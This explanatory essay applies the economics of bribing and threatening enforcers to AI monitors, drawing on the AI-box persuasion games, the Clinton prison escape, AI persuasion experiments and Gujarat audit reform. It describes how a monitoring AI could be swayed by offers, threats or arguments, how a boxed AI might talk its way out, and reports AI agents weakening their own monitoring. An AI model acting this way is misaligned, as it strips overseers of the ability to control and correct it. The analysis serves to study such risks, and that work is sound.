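# Can an enforcer be bought, threatened or talked round? Corruption of those who police capable agents

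## What it takes to corrupt an enforcer

An enforcer is a person or system that upholds a rule on someone else's behalf. Police officers, tax auditors, building inspectors and prison guards are enforcers, and so are some of the AI systems that developers now use to monitor other AI systems. An enforcer is corrupt when it knowingly lets a violation pass because the violator has paid, threatened or persuaded it. Economists have studied the problem at least since the 1970s, mainly among police and public inspectors. Their analysis applies to any enforcer, human or not, that weighs its potential gains and losses.

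The principal is the party that sets the rule and appoints the enforcer, and the agent is the party that the rule constrains. Under a city's building code, the city is the principal, the builder is the agent, and the inspector who can stop the work is the enforcer. A gatekeeper is a human enforcer whose consent the agent needs, such as a guard who holds the key to a door. An AI warden is an AI system that enforces rules on another AI system or a person. *Misalignment monitoring*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, describes one such warden, a monitor that reviews an AI agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. The monitor checks whether the agent has understood its user's instructions in consequential matters, such as the transfer of sensitive data. OpenAI warns that it can miss problems and can flag legitimate work.

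An agent can influence an enforcer through bribes, threats, persuasion or side deals. A bribe is a benefit offered on condition that the enforcer does not enforce. For example, a driver hands a traffic officer his licence with a banknote folded inside it. A threat is a harm that the agent announces and will carry out if the enforcer does enforce, as when a restaurant owner tells a health inspector that she will lose her job if she writes a bad report. Persuasion changes the enforcer's mind by argument or appeal, with no benefit or harm attached. A student might get a library fine waived by explaining that he was in hospital. The librarian may well be right to listen, which is why a principal can't simply forbid persuasion. A side deal is an agreement between agent and enforcer, hidden from the principal, that each expects the other to keep, as when a night watchman leaves a gate unlocked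 every Friday in return for an envelope of cash in his locker every Monday.

### Corruption, evasion and tampering

Violations also get past honest enforcers. In evasion, the enforcer never notices the violation, as when a builder pours the concrete before the inspector can see that steel is missing. In tampering, someone switches off or damages the enforcer, as when a builder cuts the cable of a site camera. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its AI agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring while carrying out coding tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In corruption, the enforcer works properly and sees the violation but chooses not to act on it.

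Better detection helps against evasion and better locks help against tampering, but neither does much to stop an inspector who has found a fault from agreeing to hide it. Better detection can even increase bribery, because an inspector who finds more faults can be paid to hide more of them. In the basic model in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001), the state does not try to control corruption, and every offender an officer catches pays a bribe because there is always a payment that leaves both better off.

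A corrupt system still deters a little, since offenders have to pay the bribe, but it deters much less than an honest one. Polinsky and Shavell, two economists of law, work through a case in which the fine is $10,000 and officers catch 11 per cent of offenders. With honest officers the expected penalty is $1,100, so anyone who would gain less than that from the offence obeys the law. If officers drive a fairly hard bargain and settle for bribes of $7,000, the expected penalty drops to $770. The same officers can also take money from innocent people by threatening to frame them. Obeying the law then carries an expected cost of $231, so offending costs only $539 more than obeying, about half the original $1,100.

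### The minimum bribe

Suppose that an enforcer cares only about its own payoff, and that the principal discovers a corrupt deal with probability *p*. On discovery the enforcer forfeits the bribe *b* and suffers a further loss *L*, which might be a fine, dismissal or prison. With probability 1 − *p* nobody finds out and the enforcer keeps the money. It therefore accepts only when what it expects to keep exceeds what it expects to lose:

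(1 − *p*)*b* > *pL*, or equivalently *b* > *pL* / (1 − *p*).

A self-interested enforcer takes a bribe only if the agent offers more than *pL* / (1 − *p*), the minimum bribe. Polinsky and Shavell derive the same condition, with an added term for any reward the enforcer would have earned by reporting.

Suppose an agent gains 100 by breaking the rule, and an enforcer would lose 240 if the principal caught it. If the probability of being caught, *p*, is 0.25, the enforcer's expected loss is 60. It keeps the bribe only three times in four, so the minimum bribe is 60 / 0.75 = 80. The agent will pay up to 100, so a deal is possible between 80 and 100. The price depends on bargaining power, and is 90 if they split the surplus evenly. At *p* = 0.5, the expected loss is 120 and the enforcer keeps the bribe only half the time, so the minimum bribe is 240. The agent won't pay that much, so there is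 no deal. A deal becomes impossible once *p* rises above about 0.29.

Those limits assume that a principal who discovers the deal also undoes it, so that the agent gets its money back but loses its gain. Some violations, such as publishing a secret, can't be undone, and this makes the same enforcer easier to corrupt under the same penalty. An agent that would recover its bribe on discovery and still keep its gain would pay up to 133 at *p* = 0.25, and deals would remain possible until *p* reached about 0.42.

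A principal can close the gap at *p* = 0.25 without catching anyone more often. Raising *L* from 240 to 300 lifts the minimum bribe to 100, which leaves no room for a deal. An extra penalty of 60 on the agent has the same effect, because it lowers the most the agent will pay to 80. Polinsky and Shavell show that only the sum of the two penalties decides whether a deal is possible. A reward of 15 for each honest report also works, as does a conscience, if the enforcer would give up 15 to avoid taking a bribe. Higher wages raise *L*, because a well-paid inspector loses more when the city dismisses her. Rewards, and bonds that enforcers post in advance, go back to Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974).

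Rewards look cheap in this example, but the inequality leaves out the fact that an officer who earns money for each report has a reason to invent violations. In Polinsky and Shavell's worked case, stopping bribery would take a reward of $8,000, yet the best reward for society is only $638, the most the state can pay before officers start to profit from framing the innocent. Bribery continues, at $7,546 per bribe, though the penalties still raise the gain below which people obey the law from $539 to $935. When Polinsky and Shavell give officers less bargaining power and make framing harder, the best reward rises to $9,600. Bribery then stops, but officers extort money from innocent people instead. How well rewards work thus depends on whether the principal can tell true reports from false ones.

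The value of *p* depends on somebody looking for corrupt deals, perhaps through a back-check, a second and independent inspection of a sample of the enforcer's reports. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that nobody can bribe the people who do this. If the agent can corrupt them too, the real *p* is lower than the principal thinks. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that everyone is risk-neutral, which probably makes corruption look a little easier than it is, since people who dislike risk are easier to deter.

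### The price of a threat

A threatened enforcer's calculation differs from a bribed one's, because it receives nothing that the principal could confiscate. If it yields, it faces the expected penalty, *pL*, which is 60 at *p* = 0.25. If it refuses, it faces an expected loss equal to the threatened harm multiplied by the probability that the agent means it. If the harm is 100 and the enforcer puts that probability at 0.7, the expected loss is 70 and the enforcer gives way. The agent spends nothing, since it never has to carry out the threat, whereas bribing the same enforcer would have taken at least 80. The strategy text *Credible commitments* points out that the party making a threat bears a loss when the threat fails, while an agent that offers a bribe has to pay when it works.

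Detection is also a weaker defence against threats than against bribes. The table keeps *L* at 240 and the enforcer's belief in the threat at 0.7, and rounds to whole numbers.

| Chance of discovery (*p*) | Expected penalty for yielding | Minimum bribe | Smallest harm that makes the enforcer yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 24 | 27 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 80 | 86 |
| 0.50 | 120 | 240 | 171 |
| 0.75 | 180 | 720 | 257 |
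| 1.00 | 240 | no bribe is enough | 343 |

As the probability of discovery, *p*, approaches certainty, the minimum bribe grows without limit, because the enforcer has less chance of keeping the money. The harm that an agent must threaten grows only in proportion to *p*. An enforcer who is certain that the principal will find out will still give in if the threatened harm is severe enough, and someone who fears for his family's lives may give little weight to a disciplinary hearing. The agent's gain limits the size of a bribe but not the harm it can threaten, so an agent that stands to make 100 can threaten damage worth thousands.

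Threats are limited mostly by disbelief. Once the enforcer has filed its report, revenge takes effort, carries risk and doesn't recover the agent's lost gain, so an enforcer may reasonably doubt that it will follow. *Credible commitments* examines several ways to make a threat more believable: the threatening party can reduce its own freedom of action, change its own future payoffs, or manipulate the risk that things get out of hand. The paper also rejects the common argument that a threat is credible only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatening party. A criminal gang that will face more inspectors has a reason to punish the first who refuses, so that later ones believe its threats.

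Agents can also combine a bribe with a threat, and then each can be smaller. When *p* = 0.5, no bribe was possible on its own. Suppose the agent adds a threat of 120, which the enforcer again believes with probability 0.7. The enforcer now expects to lose 84 by refusing and 120 by yielding, so the bribe only has to cover the difference of 36. Since the enforcer keeps the bribe half the time, anything above 72 is enough, and the agent can afford that.

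*Bribes and bullets* (Lessing, 2017) argues that drug cartels use violence against the state to make bribes cheaper, contrary to the usual view that they either corrupt the state or fight it. In Lessing's model, a crackdown raises the price of bribes, and cartels use violence to lower it again when corruption is widespread enough and violence brings them little additional punishment. Lessing uses the model to help explain why Brazilian cartels turned to nonviolent strategies once the state made its repression conditional on their conduct, while Mexico's war "without distinctions" encouraged attacks on the state. A principal that makes bribery more expensive should therefore expect more threats, unless it punishes threats much more severely than bribes.

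Over time, an office can also lose good enforcers to threats that nobody carries out. *Plata o Plomo?* (Spanish for "silver or lead?"; Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) puts bribes and threats into one model of political influence and examines who would still want to hold office. Threats lower the returns from the job, so able people have less reason to enter public life.

Persuasion doesn't fit either calculation. An inspector persuaded that a staircase is safe doesn't think she is breaking a rule by passing it and expects no penalty, so she hardly considers *p* or *L*. A back-check may make her more careful about what she lets herself believe, but otherwise penalties for taking money do little to deter someone who has taken none.

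### What a side deal needs

A single banknote changes hands on the spot. A side deal asks more of both parties, because each has to rely on what the other will do later. Four things must hold:

1. The enforcer must understand the offer.
2. It must want, or fear, what the agent offers.
3. It must believe that the agent will deliver.
4. It must be able to show the agent that it kept its part.

A corrupt deal can fail even when both sides would profit from it. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an inspector who finds a health violation at a restaurant and takes money to keep quiet. Nothing stops her from coming back next month to ask for more, and an owner who foresees this won't pay. Once she has taken the money, the owner can also threaten to expose her unless she returns it. Either of them may also misjudge the other. An inspector who thinks the owner is rich may hold out for a sum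 he would never pay.

People find ways round these obstacles. The inspector can agree not to collect evidence, or can hand over what she has, which leaves her little to sell a second time. She may want a reputation for keeping such bargains, since it attracts further bribes. To reduce the risk of exposure, she and the agent can avoid leaving any record of the payment. The agent still wants proof that the enforcer kept its word, but neither of them wants the principal to find it. Handing over the only copy of the evidence gives the agent that proof and leaves none for the principal. The fourth condition is much harder to meet when the enforcer's work produces nothing to hand over and the agent can't observe what the enforcer reported.

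The only condition common to every kind of corruption is that the enforcer must understand what the agent is offering, threatening or arguing. Threats and persuasion have fewer requirements than bribery. For a threat to work, the enforcer must also fear and believe it, and the agent must have some way to learn whether the enforcer gave in. Persuasion can work on an enforcer that wants nothing from the agent and fears nothing from it, provided that the enforcer can follow the argument.

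Of the conditions for corruption, the enforcer's ability to understand a proposal is the one a principal most needs to keep, because the enforcer can't do its job without it. An inspector has to be able to read a structural drawing to find a weak beam, so he can also understand a bribe offered in the margin. Similarly, an AI warden that reads another system's reasoning in order to judge it may find an offer, a threat or a clever excuse there. More capable agents require enforcers that understand more, and those enforcers can also take in subtler proposals. Understanding alone doesn't make an enforcer corrupt. A warden that wants nothing an agent could give it can refuse every offer, though it might still fall for a bad argument.

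Principals have three broad remedies. They can use incentives to make honesty the better choice for the enforcer, by raising the chance of discovery, the loss that follows discovery or the reward for a true report. They can use precommitment, acting before any offer or threat arrives to remove the enforcer's option to give way or attach a penalty to it. Or they can limit what the enforcer can understand, so that it cannot make sense of an offer, and accept that it will recognise fewer violations.

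## Human gatekeepers who gave way in the AI-box games and at Clinton prison

Confined agents have won over their keepers despite usually having little to offer or threaten them with. This happened in the AI-box role-playing games, which began in 2002, and at Clinton, a New York state prison, in 2015. The rules of the games forbade real bribes and threats, which left only persuasion. At Clinton, two employees did favours for a pair of murderers over several months and got little in return.

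### The AI-box games

An AI box is a sealed computer that lets an AI system exchange text with a human operator and affect nothing else. Some people who expected superhuman AI suggested keeping it in a box until its makers were sure it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that such a system would talk the operator into releasing it. People usually answered that an operator can always say no. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to play the AI, over a private chat channel, against people who felt sure they would refuse to release it.

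Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, with Yudkowsky as the AI. Yudkowsky would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 for keeping him in, but both let him out. The players had agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to reveal nothing afterwards except the result. Yudkowsky then wrote fuller rules, and says he had already followed the ones for the AI player.

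Under these rules, the AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything inside the story, but may not pay the real person or send anyone to threaten him. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. He must keep talking until the time is up, and he can't consult friends or share the decision with a committee. Otherwise he may resist however he likes, even by rejecting every argument without giving a reason. The AI player decides the results of any test of the AI. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one, and both players must treat it as real within the story.

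Yudkowsky later played three more games, against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out of the box. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. He has never explained his methods, beyond saying that he used no clever trick. The gatekeeper who lost the first game wrote later that he had not cared about the money and had been curious to see how Yudkowsky would do it. The gatekeeper also doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win.

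Other people have since played with mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports on one game as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and calls winning much easier than most people assume. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had won three games and lost three. Tuxedage advised other AI players to make the gatekeeper like them and to win sympathy with invented facts about themselves. One gatekeeper who held out against Tuxedage still found the game "emotionally wrecking", and said that the attack targeted a weakness he knew about but had never thought relevant. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a later account by a player who gave way. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that bored the gatekeeper.

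### What secret games can prove

Yudkowsky's opponents claimed that no words could move them, and one honest defeat refutes that claim. If a human player with two hours and no money can sometimes succeed, it would be rash to assume that a far more capable system never could. But the games can't show how often gatekeepers give way, because Yudkowsky picked his early opponents from people who wanted to use AI boxes and could not imagine losing, later players volunteered, and everyone chose whether to publish a result. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

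Secrecy also hides the reason for each defeat. Yudkowsky wanted it because readers who saw a transcript would say that they would not have given in. That is a fair worry, but without transcripts nobody can tell whether the winning argument would work outside a game. An AI player might say that a surprising defeat would alert the public to the dangers of AI. A gatekeeper who shared that concern could reasonably decide that this was worth $10, but no real operator would face the same choice. Several sceptics have offered to play on condition that both sides publish the log, and one complained that every AI player who accepted had backed out.

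Some sceptics say that the gatekeeper can't lose unless he wants to. A commenter on the frustrated AI player's account planned to answer every offer by granting that it might be true and refusing anyway, and expected two hours of boredom. The rules allow this simple precommitment, and it would probably work in the game. But people would build a real boxed system to get answers from it, and an operator who ignored everything it wrote would have no reason to keep it running. He has to weigh some of what he reads, and the system can put an argument for release among the useful answers.

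The other large difference is the stakes. Yudkowsky won both games in which the gatekeeper stood to gain $10 or $20, but only one of the three with thousands of dollars at risk. Five games are far too few to settle anything, but the pattern fits the view that people hold out better when they have more to lose by giving way. A real operator would have far more to lose than any player, but a real AI system might also have much more to offer, such as a working drug for the operator's sick child.

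Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discuss the problem in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a paper on "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Engineers can physically isolate an oracle, but somebody still has to read its answers, and the paper treats that person's openness to manipulation as a limit on what confinement can achieve. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI system but would still be potentially dangerous. The concern about manipulation doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's results, since con artists had shown long before 2002 that people can talk others into acting against their own interests. The games add an example in which the victim knew that the other player would try to persuade them.

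### Joyce Mitchell and Gene Palmer

Richard Matt and David Sweat, both convicted murderers, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility in Dannemora, New York, on 6 June 2015. Police killed Matt three weeks later and recaptured Sweat. Catherine Leahy Scott, the state's Inspector General, published a 150-page report the following year. Her investigators carried out more than 175 interviews, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*, and spoke to Sweat and Joyce Mitchell, the employee who had helped the two men most.

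Mitchell joined the prison in 2008 to supervise inmates who made clothes, and her husband Lyle worked there too. In 2013 she moved to the tailor shop, where she met Matt and Sweat. A&E reports that one co-worker later testified that she treated them like employees or friends and "didn't keep the distance". Inmates call befriending staff to get favours "downing the duck". Matt began his relationship with Mitchell only after he and Sweat had planned their escape, according to ABC7 News, so from the start he knew, and she did not, that the favours were leading to an escape.

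CNN's *Ex-prison worker Joyce Mitchell’s confession* (2015) recounts the sworn statements Mitchell gave for her guilty plea. She said Matt talked to her every day, treated her with respect and made her feel special. Within a month he asked her to telephone his daughter and find out whether a painting had arrived. Mitchell knew the rules forbade it, but she made the call, and afterwards she texted the daughter whenever he asked.

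In November Mitchell asked Matt, who was known in the prison for his art, to paint her children as an anniversary present for her husband. In return she agreed to buy him boxing gloves from a prison-approved catalogue. He also asked for two pairs of glasses with lights on them so that he and Sweat could paint at night, and she supplied them. She had no painting by the anniversary, but she went on bringing him biscuits, brownies and other food.

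Mitchell kept giving after Matt had failed to deliver the painting, so it can hardly have been what kept her involved. She said she had enjoyed the attention and "the thought of a different life". Matt could supply both without spending anything, and no search of a cell or a bank account would have found either.

Mitchell said that in April Matt kissed her without warning and forced her into sexual acts, and that she kept quiet because she feared for her husband's safety inside the prison. She also brought tools, which Matt at first told her were for making picture frames. He eventually told her the truth, and she kept helping. In a later interview reported by Time, she gave a different account, saying that she had begun by bringing biscuits and brownies and had refused to bring tools until Matt threatened to hurt her husband.

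In the first account she gradually becomes involved in the plot, and in the second she takes part because of a threat. She gave both accounts after her arrest, when she had good reason to stress her fear, so neither deserves full trust. She may well have acted out of both affection and fear, and a principal that looked only for bribes would have missed both motives.

Mitchell began to pull back shortly before the escape. Matt asked her to ring a number, pretend to be calling from a doctor's office, and collect a package for him. She started to dial several times but hung up each time before it rang. On the night of the escape, she was supposed to drug her husband, drive to meet the two men, and take them to her house, where Matt would kill her husband. Instead she had a panic attack and went to hospital, and the men escaped without her. She said she stayed away because she loved her husband.

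Each of Matt's earlier requests had been only a little worse than the one before, but he could not divide the last one into small steps. This suggests a limit to corruption by small steps, since a gatekeeper who has already agreed to a lot may still refuse an act that she can't mistake for a favour. By then, though, she may already have supplied most of what the agent needs.

Gene Palmer had been a guard at the prison for 27 years, the last eight on the honor block where Matt and Sweat lived, according to Corrections1. Matt gave him elaborate paintings and told him about other inmates' offences. Palmer brought paint and brushes in return and moved inmates at Matt's request. The Bradford Era's *Guard provided convicts tools denies knowing of escape plan* (2015) reports that he also lent Sweat tools four times over eight months. As a favour, he let Sweat alter some wiring so that the men could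 cook in their cells more easily.

The tips may have made the exchange look respectable, because guards need to know what inmates are doing. An officer who gives an informant some paint can tell himself that he is doing his job.

A week before the escape, Palmer took Matt a parcel of frozen meat that Mitchell had left for Matt, with contraband hidden inside. Based on Palmer's statements and a polygraph test, the local district attorney saw no reason to think that Palmer knew of the escape plan, according to WINK News' *Prison guard* (2015). But Palmer knew he had something to hide, and after the escape he allegedly burned some of the paintings and buried others in the woods, according to Good Morning America's *Corrections Officer Gene Palmer Gave Prison Escapees Paint and Tools*. The public radio station WAMC reported that he later pleaded guilty to one felony and two misdemeanours.

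### The rules that had lapsed

Guards at Clinton were supposed to search employees' belongings routinely but did not (WAMC, *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break*, 2016). Mitchell said she had worried about her bag at first, but nobody ever stopped her. Scott also found careless night counts, poor cell searches and weak supervision of inmates and civilian staff (Associated Press, *Investigation finds major security lapses in prison breakout*). Guards should have made more than 400 checks while Sweat was out of his cell. One proper check would have ended the plan (WAMC, *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape*, 2016).

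Supervisors had warnings about Mitchell. Officials looked into an alleged relationship between her and Sweat but dropped the inquiry for lack of evidence. The Journal reported that the prison moved Sweat out of her shop after rumours spread. But she could still reach him by giving Matt notes and photographs to pass on. Scott found that Mitchell had openly ignored her supervisors as she pursued the two men.

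These lapses help explain why Matt could get favours for so little. Suppose that an employee would lose $200,000 in wages and pension if caught, but puts the chance of being caught over one small favour at one in ten thousand. Her expected loss is $20, so a bribe of about $20 would be enough to cover it, and a little flattery may be worth that much to her. Each time a favour goes unnoticed, she also lowers her estimate of the risk.

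Past favours can also make it riskier to refuse new ones. Suppose a prison dismisses anyone who brings in anything at all, and an employee would lose 100 if dismissed. She has already brought in biscuits, with a 2 per cent chance of discovery. A second, more serious favour would raise that chance to 5 per cent and add 3 to her expected loss. If she refuses, she thinks there is a one in five chance that the inmate will report her for the biscuits, which adds about 20. She therefore expects to lose much less by agreeing, even though the inmate has made no threat.

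Mitchell spoke of fear for her husband rather than fear of exposure, so she may not have been caught in this trap. The trap still shows why a single heavy penalty for every breach is dangerous, since someone who has committed a small breach has little reason to stop there. A prison could weaken the inmate's hold by treating employees leniently if they promptly confess to minor favours. It would have to limit that leniency to minor favours, or staff could commit any breach they liked and confess afterwards.

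### AI persuaders and human strangers

Yudkowsky and Matt both had to rely on human powers of persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether current AI systems are more persuasive than humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four online experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters of world-championship standard and professional fundraisers who normally canvass in person.

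Three of the experiments concerned political opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. In the first two experiments, AI persuaders moved opinions roughly 14 points further than the control conversations did. In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had collected money for seven years.

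| AI system compared with | Outcome | AI system's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | Opinion, 0–100 scale | 6.0 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Opinion, 0–100 scale | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | Opinion, 0–100 scale | 5.9 points |
| AI system held to debaters' speed and message length | Opinion, 0–100 scale | 4.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | Donation from a £1 bonus | 14.7 pence |

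The debaters could win bonuses of £1,000, and their coaching included practice against the AI system that had beaten them, but they still lost. The AI system's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words against the debaters' 54, and it replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down and shortened its messages, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

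These results show that AI systems can be better persuaders than skilled humans, but we can't infer from them how often a trained guard would open a door. The participants weren't guarding anything, broke no rule by changing their minds, and could lose at most £1 by being generous, whereas a gatekeeper has instructions, perhaps some training, and a job to lose. An average shift of 14 points on an opinion scale is also weak evidence of how many people would take a forbidden step.

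Other differences make a real gatekeeper's position worse. The participants had short conversations with a stranger, whereas an operator might talk to the same AI system every day for months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading helps if a gatekeeper can change his mind later, but not if giving way once during the conversation lets the AI system out.

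The finding about volume suggests that, as a precaution, a principal could cap the length and speed of the messages an AI system sends to its gatekeeper, though this would make its answers slower and less useful. Yudkowsky's games had such a cap because he had to type. But a cap would at best make the system only as persuasive as a very good debater, and it may do little to prevent the kind of slow attachment that drew in Mitchell.

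### Alone with the agent

The Clinton case is the clearest example of gradual commitment, progressing from a phone call to smuggled tools. The donation experiment offers weaker evidence. Participants rated the AI system 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on "commitment escalation", the tactic of building on small agreements to reach larger ones. But these ratings record participants' impressions, and they favoured the AI system on every tactic in the survey. It is impossible to know whether anything similar happened in the AI-box games while the players keep what was said secret.

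Isolation is easier to see. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the gatekeeper must stay in the conversation for two hours and cannot ask a friend whether an argument makes sense. Mitchell had colleagues and supervisors around her, but she hid the worst parts of the relationship from them and nobody checked her bag, so she was in effect alone with Matt's version of events. Participants in the persuasion experiments also had nobody else to consult during the conversation, and the AI system presented claims faster than they could check them.

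In all these cases, the agent needed only one person's consent for the step it wanted. Yudkowsky suggested a variant of his game in which a whole committee must agree to release the AI, and another in which any single member can release it. If each of two gatekeepers has a 30 per cent chance of giving way, and their decisions are independent, an agent that needs both succeeds 9 per cent of the time, while an agent that needs only one succeeds 51 per cent of the time. Clinton was closer to the second arrangement, since Matt could get some favours from Mitchell and others from Palmer, and neither had to approve what the other did.

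The 9 per cent figure is too optimistic if both gatekeepers hear the same argument, because whatever convinces one may convince the other. The second gatekeeper is a safer check if they never talk to the agent and judge only the result. The officers at Clinton's front gate could have done this by opening Mitchell's bag, without knowing anything about Matt or his paintings.

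## How Gujarat's pollution auditors were made more honest

In Gujarat, a state in western India, economists measured how checking enforcers' work affects their honesty. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. The economists changed how auditors of industrial pollution were assigned, paid and supervised, and then measured the pollution themselves.

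### Auditors whom the plants hired

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought the board's own inspections were failing, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. An audit team visits the plant in three seasons, for about a day each time, samples its air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the board. The board is the principal, the plant is the agent and the auditor is the enforcer, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

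The board recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure. But an auditor who reported a violation could still expect the plant to hire someone else next time, while a reputation for leniency brought in customers, so the audit contract itself could serve as a bribe.

Many auditors seem never to have done the work, judging by what they charged. Plants under this system paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that some reports sold for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. The board believed the reports were inaccurate and gave them little more than a formal review.

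The auditors' readings looked suspicious. The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust that leaves a boiler's chimney, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, and put 73 per cent of them in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit.

Bunching of this kind could occur without fraud if plants cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator set the limit at a level that most plants already met. Duflo and colleagues tested both explanations by sending independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The engineers found 59 per cent of plants over the particulate limit and only 19 per cent in the narrow band just below it. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. That makes sense if auditors were inventing numbers, since a reading just under the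 limit takes no effort to write down and attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

### The reform

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the report showed, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings in unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit. The colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they had no business to win from the plants they visited.

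In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the audit reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely those readings varied. They averaged these scores for each auditor, and an auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks scored zero. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The bonus left average pay unchanged at 45,000 rupees.

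A bonus for accuracy is safer than a bounty for violations, because an exaggerated reading differs from the back-check just as an understated one does. But the formula averaged positive and negative differences together, so an auditor could in principle offset an understated reading for one pollutant with an overstated reading for another.

The changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still taken money from the plant. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have helped auditors win business despite the back-checks. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid the old prices, they could not have afforded to do the sampling.

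### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked plants under both systems. The table compares the results. The narrow band is again 75 to 100 per cent of the limit.

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings in the narrow band, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings in the narrow band, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
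| Readings of all pollutants falsely shown as compliant | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but didn't end them. Auditors still reported far more plants just below the particulate limit than the back-checks found.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better firms joining the scheme, and it looks as if the auditors' incentives mattered more than their characters.

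About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants in the reformed system had reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water, with no clear change in air pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants.

When the board's own inspectors found a plant slightly over a pollution limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent when a plant exceeded ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters. An honest enforcer is of limited use to a principal that doesn't act on the enforcer's reports.

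The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The estimate depends a good deal on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had records of violations. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

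A parallel trial increased the number of government inspections. A preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that going from two inspections a year to four led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggest that the extra inspections did little to deter firms because any penalty was still several steps away. The estimated fall in pollution, about 0.1 standard deviations, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the result doesn't show that extra inspections are useless.

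### Which change did the work?

Every plant in the reformed system received the whole package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of its parts. The best evidence on a single part concerns the bonus. Reported pollution at the reformed plants drifted down during the first year, as it would if plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Apparently, auditors had still been underreporting pollution until then. But because this is a comparison over time, the jump could also reflect something else that changed at the reformed plants at the same time.

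Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks mattered too. When the colleges began to check plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently been checked at one of these plants started to report more accurately at others, apparently because they realised that checks were now possible. A recent check made no difference at reformed plants, where auditors already expected checks.

The higher fee probably did little by itself. A firm working under both systems had the extra income even when it audited unreformed plants, yet it reported more honestly only at the reformed ones. Duflo and colleagues also estimate that, on average, the reform raised an auditor's fee by about 21,000 rupees but honest work raised its costs by about 26,000, so honest work wasn't more profitable.

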